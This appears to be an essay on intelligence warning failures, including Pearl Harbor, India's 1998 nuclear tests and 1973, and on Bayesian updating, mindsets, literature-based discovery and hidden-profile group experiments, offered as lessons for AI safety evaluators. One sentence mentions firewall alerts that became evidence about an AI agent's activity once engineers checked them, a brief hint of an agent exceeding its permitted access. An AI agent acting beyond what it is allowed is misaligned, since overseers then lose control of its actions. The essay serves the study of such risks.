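Blum and Paté-Cornell asked what a careful analyst could have inferred from the Japanese carriers' silence. Their imaginary analyst works in the Navy's War Plans Division and revises her estimates every twelve hours from 27 November. The model treats as certain a naval station's report on 26 November that the carriers were still in home waters, although Frank writes that the Americans had lost track of them after the 17th. The analyst considers six possible targets, with starting probabilities based loosely on what officials were writing at the time. After allowing for the breakdown of talks with Japan and the reported formation of two Japanese task forces, she gives Manila Bay an 85.5 percent chance of being the target and Oahu about 9.5 percent.

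She then hears nothing from the carriers and must interpret the silence. Blum and Paté-Cornell assume that, with a working listening station, the chance of silence in any half-day is 80 percent if the carriers are in home waters or on the open ocean, 50 percent if they are near one of the targets, and 20 percent if they are near China or the Mandates, a group of Japanese-held islands where heavy radio traffic was normal. A silent half-day is thus four times as likely if the carriers are on the open ocean as if they are near the Mandates, but it does not help her distinguish the open ocean from home waters. Naval intelligence was right that silence was consistent with carriers in port, but it was equally consistent with carriers on their way to Hawaii.

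By 6 December, after ten days of silence, the analyst still puts the chance of an attack on Oahu within a week at only 2.5 percent. Yet in Blum and Paté-Cornell's model, the best decision is to issue an alert for Oahu on 2 December, when the probability is too small to show up on their graph. This is because they assume that an unwarned attack on Oahu would be 100,000 times as bad as an alert.

The case for an alert depends heavily on that ratio. At 100,000 to 1, a thousand unnecessary alerts would do only 1 percent as much harm as one missed attack, so it would be hard to justify ever standing down. On 5 December the analyst puts the chance of an attack on the fleet within four days at about half a percent, which would justify an alert only if a missed attack did at least 200 times as much harm as an unnecessary alert. Blum and Paté-Cornell found no record of how the military chiefs weighed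 these harms, and they admit that their own figures rest only on their sense of history. They also treat every alert as equally harmful, with no allowance for lost trust.

For these reasons the date of 2 December means little. A more useful result is that officials could have thought Manila nine times as likely a target as Oahu and still had good reason to protect the fleet at Oahu. The officers who dismissed a raid on Hawaii were asking which attack was most likely, but they should also have asked which attacks were likely enough, given the damage, to be worth guarding against.

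The model also fills some gaps in the simple theory. The analyst can choose among alerts for different places, and she can wait. An alert for Oahu needs only two days' lead time, so an earlier one has no benefit, and waiting may bring better evidence. She judges how probable each signal is as it arrives, so she doesn't need to know the two bell curves in advance. Blum and Paté-Cornell chose this method over the optimal receiver that engineers had designed in the 1950s, because the receiver requires known and fixed probabilities for noise alone and for signal plus noise. Their method takes about 14,000 probability estimates, though simple rules supply most of them.

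She still depends on her starting assumptions. If she starts out far too confident about Manila, that error will persist through every update, and silence alone would take well over ten days to correct it. She also cannot receive an alert for a crisis she never put into the model.

### A signal of what?

In practice, nobody labels signals in advance. In an experiment on baggage screening, the psychologist knows which images contain a target and can count the misses. The example of 2,000 reports likewise specifies that four of them matter. A real evaluator can't calculate her d′ until somebody has established which reports mattered, and that may take years or never happen. Until then, a finding is a signal only relative to a hypothesis about what it might indicate. The firewall alerts at Alibaba, for instance, became evidence about the ROME team's agent only after the engineers checked them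 against the agent's activity.

Short's response to the warning of 27 November shows how much the reading of a warning depends on which danger the reader expects. Expecting sabotage, he put extra guards on duty and had his aircraft parked close together, away from their protective shelters, so that they would be easier to guard. This also made them easy targets from the air. A single yes-or-no threshold cannot describe this mistake, because Short raised an alarm for the wrong danger.

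Even when people agree on a signal in advance, it may not come in time. In November 1941, American intelligence learned that Japan might announce a crisis through weather phrases in its radio broadcasts, with "east wind rain" meaning trouble with the United States. Correll reports that the only confirmed broadcast of such a phrase concerned Britain and came on the evening of 7 December, Washington time, hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

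One remedy is to keep more hypotheses in mind, but this also produces more false alarms. In the table, a false-alarm rate of 3.6 percent produced 71 false alarms. Suppose the evaluator checks every report for ten dangers instead of one, with that same rate for each. If the errors are independent, about 30 percent of harmless reports will be flagged at least once, or roughly 600 a year. She would have to raise her thresholds or learn enough about each danger to tell real warnings from false ones more reliably.

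Schelling wrote that the danger lay in "a poverty of expectations", or having too few hypotheses, rather than in reading signals with too little skill. But American officers had thought of a raid on Pearl Harbor. The Navy had included one in its annual exercises since 1928, and in March 1941 two senior officers in Hawaii wrote that a fast raiding force might arrive without any warning from intelligence. By November their colleagues had largely stopped worrying about a raid because Japan's moves in Asia gave them more pressing things to expect. Their problem was a mindset that made a known danger seem hardly worth considering.

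## How expectations shape what a finding means

A reader can find and flag the right passage and still interpret it in a way that leaves her view of the danger unchanged. The evaluator who read the compression table as news about costs did this.

Heuer traces such mistakes to how people perceive things in general. In *Perception*, a chapter of his book, he argues that people tend to perceive what they expect, and that they need more and clearer information to recognise something unexpected. In one experiment he cites, psychologists flashed pictures of playing cards on a screen, including trick cards with red spades and black hearts. People identified the normal cards faster and more accurately. Once they knew about the trick cards, they got better at identifying them, but they still did worse than with normal cards. Warning an analyst about her expectations will therefore only partly help.

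### Quick to form, slow to change

Heuer also describes a series of drawings that gradually change from a man into a woman. People who see only a drawing from the middle are equally likely to see a man or a woman. People who start at the man's end go on seeing a man long after a newcomer would see a woman, and the reverse is true for people who start at the woman's end. Heuer concludes that mindsets form quickly and resist change, and that people fit new information into the mindset they already have. He thinks this is why an analyst new to a country sometimes notices things that colleagues with ten years' experience have overlooked.

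He thinks analysts need mindsets, because nobody could get through a day's reports without some preconceptions about what matters and what is related to what. He advises analysts to state their assumptions openly so that other people can challenge them. The CIA's *Combating Mindset* is more positive about mindsets. It argues that analysts are paid to have one, because it lets them judge which of two events is more likely before they have read the morning's reports, and that a mindset built on hard work is usually reliable. The article also warns that analysts on difficult subjects may rely on their mindsets so heavily that they skimp on checking evidence and looking for other explanations.

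An experiment by Bruner and Potter (1964) suggests that an early guess can make it harder to recognise something even as the evidence improves. They projected out-of-focus pictures of ordinary things, such as a dog on grass, a fire hydrant and a motorway junction seen from the air, and slowly brought them into focus. The blurrier the picture was at the start, or the longer people looked at the blur, the clearer it had to become before they recognised it. *Perception as hypothesis testing* (1978) quotes Bruner and Potter's conclusion that recognition of the clearer image is "substantially delayed", and *Object Recognition's Garden Path* cites studies from 1946 and 1951 that also found a delay.

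Heuer's explanation is that people form a tentative idea of what a blurred picture shows, grow more confident in it, and fit each slightly clearer view to it until the contradiction becomes obvious. If this also happens with written evidence, an analyst who has followed a problem from the beginning is at a disadvantage to a minister who first looks at it when the evidence is better. The analyst's job adds to this disadvantage because her readers most want an interpretation in the first two or three days after an event, and once she has written one, she and her agency have an interest in standing by it.

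Heuer is careful to say "if", and documents are very different from pictures. An analyst can reread in June what she received in January. She also can't wait until the evidence is clear, because a warning may then be too late. Heuer suggests suspending judgment for as long as possible, but he also suggests re-examining important questions from scratch every so often, which seems easier to do.

### When it is reasonable to doubt the evidence

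Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that reading evidence through a theory can be rational. Facts mean little until a theory connects them, and a theory that has explained a great deal shouldn't be abandoned over one conflicting report, because the report may be wrong. Scientists treat odd results this way and could make little progress otherwise. Suppose a small company announces that its tiny AI model beats every large one at mathematics. An evaluator who has seen a dozen such claims fail because the test questions had leaked into the training data is right to suspect another leak.

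Jervis also thought that people who turn out to be right are rarely better at judging particular pieces of evidence than those who turn out to be wrong. The people who were right had expectations that happened to fit the situation better. An inquiry that attributes their success to open-mindedness may therefore be mistaken.

But a person can also hold on to a theory for bad reasons. Jervis, quoted by Heuer, writes that people fit new information to an existing image more readily when the information is ambiguous, when they are confident in the image, and when they are committed to it. Ambiguity is a good reason to change one's mind less, and so is confidence if it is justified. Commitment is a bad reason, because an analyst's signature on last month's report is not evidence about the country she is studying.

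### Five findings about one factory

The odds form of Bayes' rule, which gave the threshold for flagging a report, also shows how much a finding should change someone's mind:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

Suppose an inspector wonders whether a pesticide factory is secretly making a nerve agent. Before reading anything, she puts the chance at 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99. Over five months she reads a job advertisement, a customs record, a patent application, a building permit and a waste filing. Each has an innocent explanation, but a factory making the agent would be three times as likely to generate it as a factory that wasn't.

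Assume that the five findings are independent, meaning that among factories that make the agent, one of these documents makes the others no more likely, and the same is true among factories that don't. The inspector can then multiply the likelihood ratios:

(1 ÷ 99) × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 ÷ 99

No single document would convince anyone, but together the five make the nerve agent more likely than not. The probability rises to about 3 percent after the first document, then to 8, 21, 45 and finally about 71 percent, which is odds of about 2.5 to 1.

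Suppose she judges each document by itself. In January she reads the job advertisement, calculates 3 percent, decides that the factory is probably harmless, and forgets about it. In February she starts again from 1 percent with the customs record. She can go on like this for years without getting past 3 percent, even though she judges each document correctly. American analysts had a similar problem before the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. According to the intelligence agencies' own review, which Heuer quotes, analysts hastily compared each day's material with the previous day's and produced items in "assembly line fashion", without systematically considering the accumulated evidence.

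However, 3 percent is the right answer if all five documents repeat one rumour from a trade newsletter, because only the first then counts as evidence. Heuer's chapter *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence* warns that people are too impressed by consistent evidence and not concerned enough about whether it is reliable. The inspector cannot choose between 3 and 71 percent until she finds out where each document got its information.

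She can also go wrong by counting her expectation twice. The odds of 1 to 99 already include it. If she also tells herself each time that a pesticide company would surely have an innocent reason, and so treats a likelihood ratio of 3 as 1.5, she will end up at about 7 percent. She can reasonably think a report is probably wrong because what it describes is so unlikely, but the report should still multiply her odds by the same factor as a more suspicious person's.

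A sufficiently low starting point can justify what looks like stubbornness. If only one factory in 10,000 made the agent, the same five independent findings would bring the probability to just 2.4 percent. Someone watching the inspector shrug off five warnings in a row could not tell from that alone whether she was closed-minded. (Even 2.4 percent might be worth a visit to the factory, given the harm a nerve agent can do.)

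### More data and more confidence

In a 1973 talk to investment professionals, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, the psychologist Paul Slovic gave reason to doubt that people faced with unclear evidence would be helped by their natural response of gathering more. He had been studying people who predict horse races.

The CIA's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), another chapter of Heuer's book, describes the experiment. Eight experienced handicappers looked at a list of 88 facts about a racehorse, such as the weight it would carry and the jockey's record. Each chose the 5 facts he would most want to know, then the top 10, 20 and 40. The researchers gave the handicappers real data from 40 past races, with the names removed, and asked them to predict the first five horses in each. They predicted every race four times, with 5, 10, 20 and 40 facts, and stated how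 confident they were.

According to Collins, in *Additional information*, the handicappers picked the winner 17 percent of the time when they had 5 facts per horse. There were ten horses in each race, so this was better than guessing. They had expected to be right 19 percent of the time. With 40 facts, they were still right 17 percent of the time on average, but they expected to be right more than 30 percent of the time. Two handicappers became more accurate, three became less accurate and three stayed the same. An extract from Slovic's talk in Big Al's *Study of Horse Handicappers* (2020) reports that they were also less consistent when they had more information, changing their rankings more when they judged a race a second time.

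Eight people is a small sample, but Heuer cites similar results from other fields. In one study, 32 psychologists read a man's case file in four parts and answered the same 25 questions about his personality after each. They became much more confident as they read, but their accuracy barely changed.

In the factory example, four more documents raised the probability from 3 to 71 percent because they were independent of one another and equally informative. The handicappers, by contrast, had already chosen the facts they thought most useful, and much of the rest probably repeated them. Heuer accepts that new information can help when it corrects a fact on which the judgment depends or changes the analyst's view of which facts matter. More detail about things she has already considered mostly makes her feel better informed.

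Douglas MacEachin, a former head of analysis at the CIA, takes a similar view in his foreword to Heuer's book. He writes that analysts too often interpret new information through their existing model instead of using it to reassess that model. He also says that, after more than thirty years in intelligence, he believes there is no such thing as too much information or expertise. The two views are compatible, because a safety team that asks for another fifty reports may benefit from them if it is willing to revise its idea of what is dangerous.

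### India's nuclear tests

On 4 February 1998 the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party, published its manifesto for India's general election. Its defence chapter, *Our Nation's Security*, lists six commitments on external security, the second of which is to reconsider India's nuclear policy and "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons", which means bringing them into service. Specialists noticed the pledge, and a disarmament journal reported it in that month's issue under the heading *BJP Manifesto Pledges Openly Pro-Nuclear-Weapons Stance* (1998). In April the Indian magazine Frontline (1998) pointed out that the party had made the same pledge in 1996.

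The BJP won the most seats, and its leader, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, became prime minister on 19 March. India tested nuclear devices underground at Pokhran, in the Thar Desert, on 11 May and again on 13 May. American intelligence agencies had given no warning. The head of the State Department's intelligence bureau told a reporter, "We were all wrong," according to *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998), a report for Congress.

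They had some good reasons for doubt. The manifesto's defence chapter does not mention testing, and its first commitment is to set up a National Security Council, which would carry out India's first strategic defence review. India had tested only once before, in 1974, and every major party wanted to keep the nuclear option open. *After BJP Election Win, Leaders Soften Line on Nuclear Weapons* (Diamond, 1998) reported at the time that the party's leaders had moderated their language after winning. On 10 April Vajpayee appointed a task force to begin the promised review, which could take years in India. When the American envoy Bill Richardson visited Delhi four days later, Indian leaders told him there was nothing to worry about.

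Vajpayee's government decided on 8 April to test nuclear weapons. Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, describes a CIA paper dated 13 April on the new government's problems and prospects. The paper hardly discusses nuclear weapons, and where it does, it suggests that no change of policy is imminent.

#### What the Indians hid

American satellites detected India's preparations for a nuclear test in 1995, and diplomatic pressure helped persuade the Indian government to call it off. That pressure may also have taught the Indians what the satellites could see. In 1998 their scientists worked while no satellite was overhead, and only a few officials knew of the plan. Fair (2005), in *Learning to Think the Unthinkable*, adds that Pokhran had been so active over the previous few years that a little more activity was hard to notice.

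India's concealment explains why analysts saw no preparations for its 1998 nuclear test, but not why they found this so reassuring. Suppose that in 1995 satellites would have caught nine out of ten preparations for a test. If no test was coming, analysts would certainly have seen nothing, so the lack of evidence should have cut the odds of a test to a tenth of what they were. Now suppose that by 1998 India had learned to hide so well that satellites would catch only three in ten. The same lack of evidence should then have cut the odds by less than a third. The success of 1995 had made a later lack of evidence less informative, but Richelson suggests that it may have made analysts find it more reassuring, by helping to convince them that India would not go through with a test.

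The private assurances deserved even less weight, because the government would have told Richardson not to worry whether it had no plans to test or was planning a surprise test. American officials whom Fair interviewed in early 1999 maintained that the BJP had deliberately misled them. That was probably true, although it was also convenient for them to believe, and several admitted that the main American fault was being so willing to believe the party.

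#### The assumption about the BJP

After the tests, the director of central intelligence asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, to review what had gone wrong. The full report remains classified, but Jeremiah described his findings at a press conference on 2 June 1998. His main conclusion was that both intelligence analysts and policymakers had expected the BJP to behave as Americans would. American parties often drop a campaign promise once they learn how much it would cost to keep, and testing would cost India a good deal in trade and aid. When a reporter asked how much of this was an American failure and how much was India's success at keeping a secret, Jeremiah said it was about equal.

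Jeremiah also found failures at other steps. The agencies took many more satellite pictures than their staff could examine, and they did not coordinate well. He recommended addressing the problem of mindset by consulting outside experts more systematically and bringing in analysis specialists to encourage people to consider contrary hypotheses. But outsiders can share the same expectation. Best quotes a respected scholar of India who wrote in Foreign Affairs, after the election, that the BJP was unlikely to antagonise the United States "by going openly nuclear".

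Best says the persistent problem is a tendency to dismiss foreign actions that seem irrational. Fair would probably object that India's tests seemed irrational only from Washington. The 1974 explosion had not given India a reliable weapon design, and its scientists had been asking for years to test again. They also believed that testing would soon have much worse consequences under new arms-control treaties, and that after a conference in September 1999 they would not be able to test at all. Fair thinks they were mistaken about the deadline. But a mistaken belief can still lead to a test, so analysts needed to know what the Indians believed in order to foresee one. The officials Fair interviewed knew that India was worried about the conference, but all of them played the worry down.

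Some people thought Americans did not predict India's 1998 nuclear tests because they saw what they wanted to see. Best quotes Sherman Kent, who was in charge of the CIA's estimates when it failed to foresee Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, on man's habit of "going for the comforting hypothesis". Heuer doubts that wishful thinking is a real tendency, because expectation usually explains the same evidence equally well. The Indian case cannot settle the question, because American officials both hoped for and expected a moderate BJP that would welcome President Clinton's planned visit.

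#### Should only the timing have surprised them?

Fair argues that the tests should have been at most a tactical surprise, meaning that Washington might reasonably have failed to foresee the date but should have expected the BJP to test. The history she gives is the best evidence for this. Indian governments considered testing in 1982 or 1983, 1995, 1996 and 1997, and drew back each time. In 1996 the prime minister was Vajpayee, in a BJP government that lasted only twelve days. Almost his first act was to approve a test. He withdrew the order because he might lose a vote of confidence, which he did, but in 1998 he won the vote. Someone who knew about some of these episodes might nonetheless have concluded that India always drew back.

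This is convincing as far as it goes, although Fair was writing with knowledge of the outcome, and American analysts did not know all of this history. They noticed activity at Pokhran in the spring of 1996 but did not realize that scientists had placed at least one nuclear device in a shaft. The manifesto alone was not conclusive either, because politicians who only wanted nationalist votes might have made the same promise. But the promise was at least some evidence, and it came from a party that had made it twice and then took power. One Pentagon official told Fair that the American ambassador, Richard Celeste, had warned that India might test within about a year. Celeste's warning was roughly right but had little effect.

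Most of the officials Fair interviewed doubted that a warning would have enabled the United States to stop the tests, and Jeremiah agreed. A warning might still have been useful, because Fair found that the government had no plan for what to do if India tested, including how to dissuade Pakistan from testing in response. Pakistan carried out its own tests before the end of May. Officials could have thought an Indian test unlikely and still judged the chance high enough to justify a few weeks' work on a plan.

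### The Israeli assumption in 1973

On 6 October 1973, Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Israeli military intelligence had believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike Israel's air bases, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Like the American belief that China needed better chips to compete in AI, this made a prediction depend on one piece of hardware. The belief was reasonable at first, because Israel's air force had destroyed Egypt's on the ground in 1967 and Egyptian leaders had also thought they needed such aircraft. But by late 1972 President Sadat had decided to fight without them. He planned a limited advance across the Suez Canal, under the protection of anti-aircraft missiles.

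Israeli analysts had plenty of contrary evidence and an explanation for each part of it. They thought the Egyptian forces massing along the canal were on an exercise, since Egypt held one most years. They believed Syria was reinforcing its front line because it feared an Israeli attack after losing a dozen aircraft in an air battle in September. Then, two days before the war, the Soviet Union began flying the families of its advisers out of both countries. This was much harder to explain, but the analysts still called war unlikely. Israel's official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, later put their persistent belief in "the conception" first among the reasons for the failure.

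Each of the Israeli explanations was plausible, and the one about exercises had been correct before. But for all of them to be true, Egypt had to be holding an exercise just as Syria became afraid and the Soviet families went home for some unrelated reason. A surprise attack explained all three events without requiring a coincidence.

### What would change the analyst's mind?

A reasonable expectation and a closed mind can look the same from the outside, because both lead an analyst to discount a series of contrary reports. One way to tell them apart is to ask her what evidence would change her judgment. The inspector with odds of 1 in 10,000 should be able to answer easily. She might say that two more independent documents as suggestive as the others would raise her estimate to about 18 percent, or that one water sample containing the agent would be enough by itself.

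Some beliefs are almost impossible to disprove. In his study of the CIA and the Iranian revolution, Jervis found that analysts expected the Shah to crack down if the unrest ever became a serious threat to him. They therefore took his restraint as a sign that he was not in serious trouble. Almost nothing short of his downfall could have counted against this view, and by then it was too late for a warning to be useful.

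An analyst's answer about what would change his mind can also sound good and be useless. In 1973, an Israeli analyst could have said he would change his mind if Egypt acquired long-range aircraft. That is specific and easy to observe, but it wrongly assumes that Egypt was still waiting for the aircraft. He needed to say what he would expect to see if Egypt had stopped waiting. Similarly, an American analyst in April 1998 might have asked for satellite pictures of test preparations, but India had had three years to learn how to hide them. It would have been better to ask about Vajpayee's meetings with two senior weapons scientists, one just before he took office and one the day after. The meetings were weak evidence, since new prime ministers often hold them, but they were harder to dismiss because Vajpayee had ordered a test in 1996.

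The analyst should answer before the evidence arrives, because afterwards she can always find a reason why it doesn't count. (Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses turns the search for contrary evidence into a written procedure.) Before the evaluator opened the 140-page report, somebody could have asked her what kind of compression result would matter for more than cost. She might well have described a copy that ran on a desktop computer and kept nine-tenths of some dangerous ability. She would then have had a reason to stop at the table on page 112.

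## Combining facts from separate documents and specialisms

Sometimes no single document contains the implication. Neither the compression table nor the water regulator's filing mentions an attack on a utility, so an evaluator could study either one at length without recognizing the danger.

The pesticide factory was an easier case because each document pointed to the nerve agent on its own. The table and the filing seem unrelated until someone compares them. To do that, a reader may need to know two fields, or to know one and be in touch with someone who works in the other.

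### Undiscovered public knowledge

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, gave the name "undiscovered public knowledge" to conclusions that follow from published work but that nobody has published. If researchers in one field have shown that A affects B, and researchers in another have shown that B affects C, anyone who reads both fields could conclude that A might affect C. But if the two groups don't read each other's work, perhaps nobody has. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, look for pairs of literatures that are both complementary, meaning that together they suggest something that neither suggests alone, and "noninteractive", meaning that neither cites the other and that other authors seldom or never cite them together.

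Swanson's first example was Raynaud's disease, in which the blood vessels of the fingers close up in the cold. According to *EpiphaNet*, he looked up articles on Raynaud's (C) and found a few reports that patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red cells (B). He then looked for articles on those blood properties whose titles did not mention Raynaud's, and learned that dietary fish oil (A) makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. This suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. Swanson (1987), in *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, compared 25 articles on what fish oil does to blood with 34 on how similar changes might relieve the disease. No citation or other bibliographic clue pointed to the connection.

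He and Neil Smalheiser later wrote a program, ARROWSMITH, to help with such searches. The user chooses a problem, C, and either supplies a candidate for A or picks one from a list that the program generates. The program takes the titles of articles on A and on C from MEDLINE, a medical database that then held 8 million records. It discards about 5,000 uninformative words and lists the remaining words that appear in both sets of titles. The user then reads the titles that share a word and judges whether they form an argument. By 1996 they had seven examples.

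One of the seven is a warning about indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug. Doctors had some evidence that it might protect people against Alzheimer's disease, but Swanson and Smalheiser found an indirect link suggesting that it might also make patients' thinking worse, and they alerted neuroscientists. In this case the two literatures did cite each other. People had been combining them for years for a different purpose, but had apparently published nothing about this risk.

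#### Did fish oil work?

In 1988 doctors at Albany Medical College reported a trial of fish oil in 32 people with Raynaud's. Swanson presented it as support for his method in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989). The detailed results, in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), are more mixed. Patients took twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, and the researchers timed how long cold took to trigger an attack in their fingers. After six weeks, the median time in the fish oil group had risen from about 31 minutes to about 46. Among people whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease, the researchers could no longer provoke an attack in 5 of 11 who took fish oil, compared with 1 of 9 who took olive oil. If two of those five had still had attacks, the gap would have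 halved. Patients whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease did not benefit.

Later evidence has not added much. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine* (2009) pooled 20 trials of alternative treatments for Raynaud's, including three of essential fatty acids, the family that includes fish oil's active ingredients. It reports no significant benefit from any nutritional supplement, but describes most of the trials as poor. *Rethinking Strategies for a Pharmaceutical Approach to Pain* (Frech, Frech and colleagues, 2025) reports that the United States still had no approved drug for the condition and that treatment guidelines concentrated on widening the blood vessels. Almost forty years on, the most famous product of Swanson's method is still a reasonable hypothesis supported by one small, encouraging trial. That doesn't count heavily against the method, because he and Smalheiser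 claimed only that it could find connections worth investigating. Such connections still need testing, because even if A affects B and B affects C, A's effect on B may be too small to matter.

It is also unclear how far the connection had gone unnoticed. Belch, Shaw and colleagues had already given Raynaud's patients a different oil, as they reported in *Evening primrose oil (Efamol) in the treatment of Raynaud's phenomenon*. They wanted to increase the body's production of a substance that doctors used against the disease, which was a different rationale from Swanson's argument about thick blood, but a related one. Swanson and Smalheiser concede that nobody can know whether a connection has already occurred to someone, and they confine their claims to what is in print. The distinction matters to a safety community because a danger that appears in no publication may be well known to a few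 specialists, or to someone who intends to exploit it.

#### Too many connections

The method has a serious noise problem. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes an automated search that started from Raynaud's and ranked everything indirectly connected with it by the number of shared links. Fish oil came 1,025th. A similar search starting from migraine ranked magnesium, the subject of another of Swanson's examples, 166th. (The paper notes that Swanson did not search in this open-ended way himself, which seems to conflict with the account in *EpiphaNet*.) A specialist who spent ten minutes on each candidate would need more than four working weeks to reach fish oil, and almost everything ranked above it might be worthless.

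The number of possible connections also grows faster than the number of documents. A thousand specialties form 499,500 pairs, and two thousand form 1,999,000, so doubling the specialties roughly quadruples the pairs. Swanson and Smalheiser thought this growth was the real information explosion. So "read more widely" is poor advice to an evaluator unless it comes with some idea of where to look. She could start from a danger and work backwards, as Swanson started from a disease. If she asks what an attacker would need to damage a water utility, she will soon want to know who can find flaws in the control software and how quickly utilities fix them.

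*Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* notes that Swanson was a mathematician and information scientist, not a physician, and that he applied the same approach to viruses as weapons. Yet he and Smalheiser wrote that recognising a meaningful connection takes a high level of subject expertise. An outsider like Swanson may be well placed to notice that two literatures have something in common, but will probably need a specialist to judge whether the connection is meaningful.

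### A Soviet theory and an American aircraft

In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a short book on diffraction, the way waves bend and spread when they meet an edge. By the usual account, the authorities let him publish because they saw no military or economic value in it. The US Air Force translated the book in 1971. A few years later Denys Overholser, a radar specialist at the Skunk Works, where Lockheed built its secret aircraft, realised how he could use it.

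A radar sends out radio waves and detects their echoes. Engineers could already calculate fairly well how a wave reflects off a large flat surface. They had more trouble with the edges, which scatter some of the wave in many directions. Ufimtsev developed a way to calculate the scattering from the edges, and engineers could add this to the reflection from the surfaces.

For most purposes this was a refinement, but it became much more important to people considering an aircraft made of flat panels. A flat panel reflects radar much as a mirror reflects light, so a designer can tilt the panels to send nearly all of the reflection away from the radar. Much of the remaining echo comes from the edges, and the designer has to calculate it to know how visible the aircraft will be. Flat panels also suited the computers of the 1970s, which could work through a shape panel by panel and edge by edge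 but would have struggled with smooth curves.

Lockheed's engineers also knew that Soviet surface-to-air missiles were improving and that the Pentagon wanted an aircraft that could get past them. They had colleagues who could make a very awkward shape fly, and access to ranges where they could check the predictions against real radar. The test aircraft, Have Blue, first flew on 1 December 1977. The F-117 Nighthawk, which was developed from it, entered service in October 1983.

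Ufimtsev's book on diffraction set out a method of calculation. Its strategic implication was that the Soviet Union's radar defences might soon be worth much less, but a reader could not have learned that from the book alone. Soviet officials had the text in their own language nine years before the American translation, and its author was available to answer questions. They apparently lacked an aircraft designer working on a problem the method could help solve.

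The book's importance is easy to overstate. Lockheed had been reducing the radar echoes of its aircraft since the 1950s and would presumably have kept trying without Ufimtsev, with more models and more testing. The case also differs from Swanson's in that Overholser was a radar specialist reading radar theory, not an outsider to the subject. The theory came to him from another country and another language, and he then had to connect it with aircraft design, which was going on around him at work.

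### Groups that have all the facts

When no single reader knows enough, several people can meet to combine their knowledge, but they may spend the meeting telling one another what they all know already. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, showed this with students who met in groups of four to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president.

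The psychologists wrote 16 items of information about each candidate. Candidate A had eight good points, and B and C had four each. All three had four bad points, and the remaining items were neutral. In some groups, every member read all the items. In others, each member read only some of them, but the four members together had them all, an arrangement called a hidden profile. The table shows how one version made A look worse than B to every member.

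| | Good points of A | Bad points of A | Good points of B | Bad points of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the information | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| What each member read | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Each of the four members had a different two of candidate A's eight good points. If they had all read theirs out, the group would have seen that A was the best candidate. The psychologists had even told them that their information might differ.

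Of the 18 groups in which everyone had read everything, 83 percent chose A, compared with only seven of the 38 groups with split information (18 percent). In the version shown in the table, discussion made matters worse, raising the share of members who preferred B from 61 to 75 percent. The seven groups that chose A despite split information had all, by chance, started with at least two members who favoured it.

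Stasser and Titus explain this by two biases in what people bring up. People mention facts that support the choice they already favour, and a fact that everybody knows has more chances to come up. Suppose each member of a group of four independently has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact she knows. There is then a 76 percent chance that somebody raises a fact all four know, but only a 30 percent chance that a fact known to one member comes up.

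The psychologists split the information in an especially misleading way, so their result shows how badly a group can do, not how badly groups usually do. But the effect also appears across many other studies. A meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies from 25 years of research. Groups with split information were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had everything, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. *Zoom and its Discontents* cites research in which clinical teams were significantly more likely to reach a wrong diagnosis when the facts of a case formed a hidden profile. It also reports that, in the meta-analysis, groups that met by computer shared unique facts about as well as groups that met in person, which is mildly reassuring for communities that talk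 mostly online.

Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'*, also report from the meta-analysis that the amount of unique information a group mentioned had a correlation of 0.56 with the quality of its decision. The share of discussion spent on unique information had a correlation of only 0.25. Squaring these correlations shows that they account for about 31 and 6 percent of the variation in decision quality, in the statistical sense. Mentioning each unique fact at all therefore seems to matter more than dwelling on it, though a correlation can't prove this.

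Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation that almost half of groups would fail to solve a hidden profile even if members shared every fact, because people give more weight to facts that suit their first preference. One experiment suggests that groups can reduce this mindset problem by exchanging facts before stating preferences. Of the groups that did so, 40 percent found the right answer, compared with 7 percent of those whose members stated their preferences first.

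Groups of AI agents reproduce many of the failures of human groups. *Consilience* (2026) describes 65 hidden-profile tasks for groups of agents built on language models, in which each agent receives the common information and one private clue. For the test to be fair, an agent with all the facts must usually get the task right. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) suggests a success rate of at least 80 percent for such an agent, and no more than 20 percent for agents with partial facts before they confer. This suggests that, where possible, it is simpler to give both documents to one reader, human or machine, although somebody still has to know which two documents to choose.

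### Is AI safety too insular?

Critics sometimes call AI safety insular, meaning that its researchers mostly read and talk to one another, share many assumptions, and pay too little attention to people in other fields. If so, they are likely to miss implications that depend on a regulator's filing or a Chinese engineering report. The evidence on hidden profiles supports only part of this criticism.

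One experiment suggests that people who know each other may pool information better than strangers do. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups of three a case to solve and varied how well the members knew one another. When everyone had all the clues, groups of strangers were the most likely to identify the right suspect. When each member had clues that the others lacked, the groups that did best were those in which all three members, or two of the three, knew each other. The researchers suggest that familiar members pooled their information, whereas strangers simply added up their opinions. People may find it easier to bring up an odd fact among friends.

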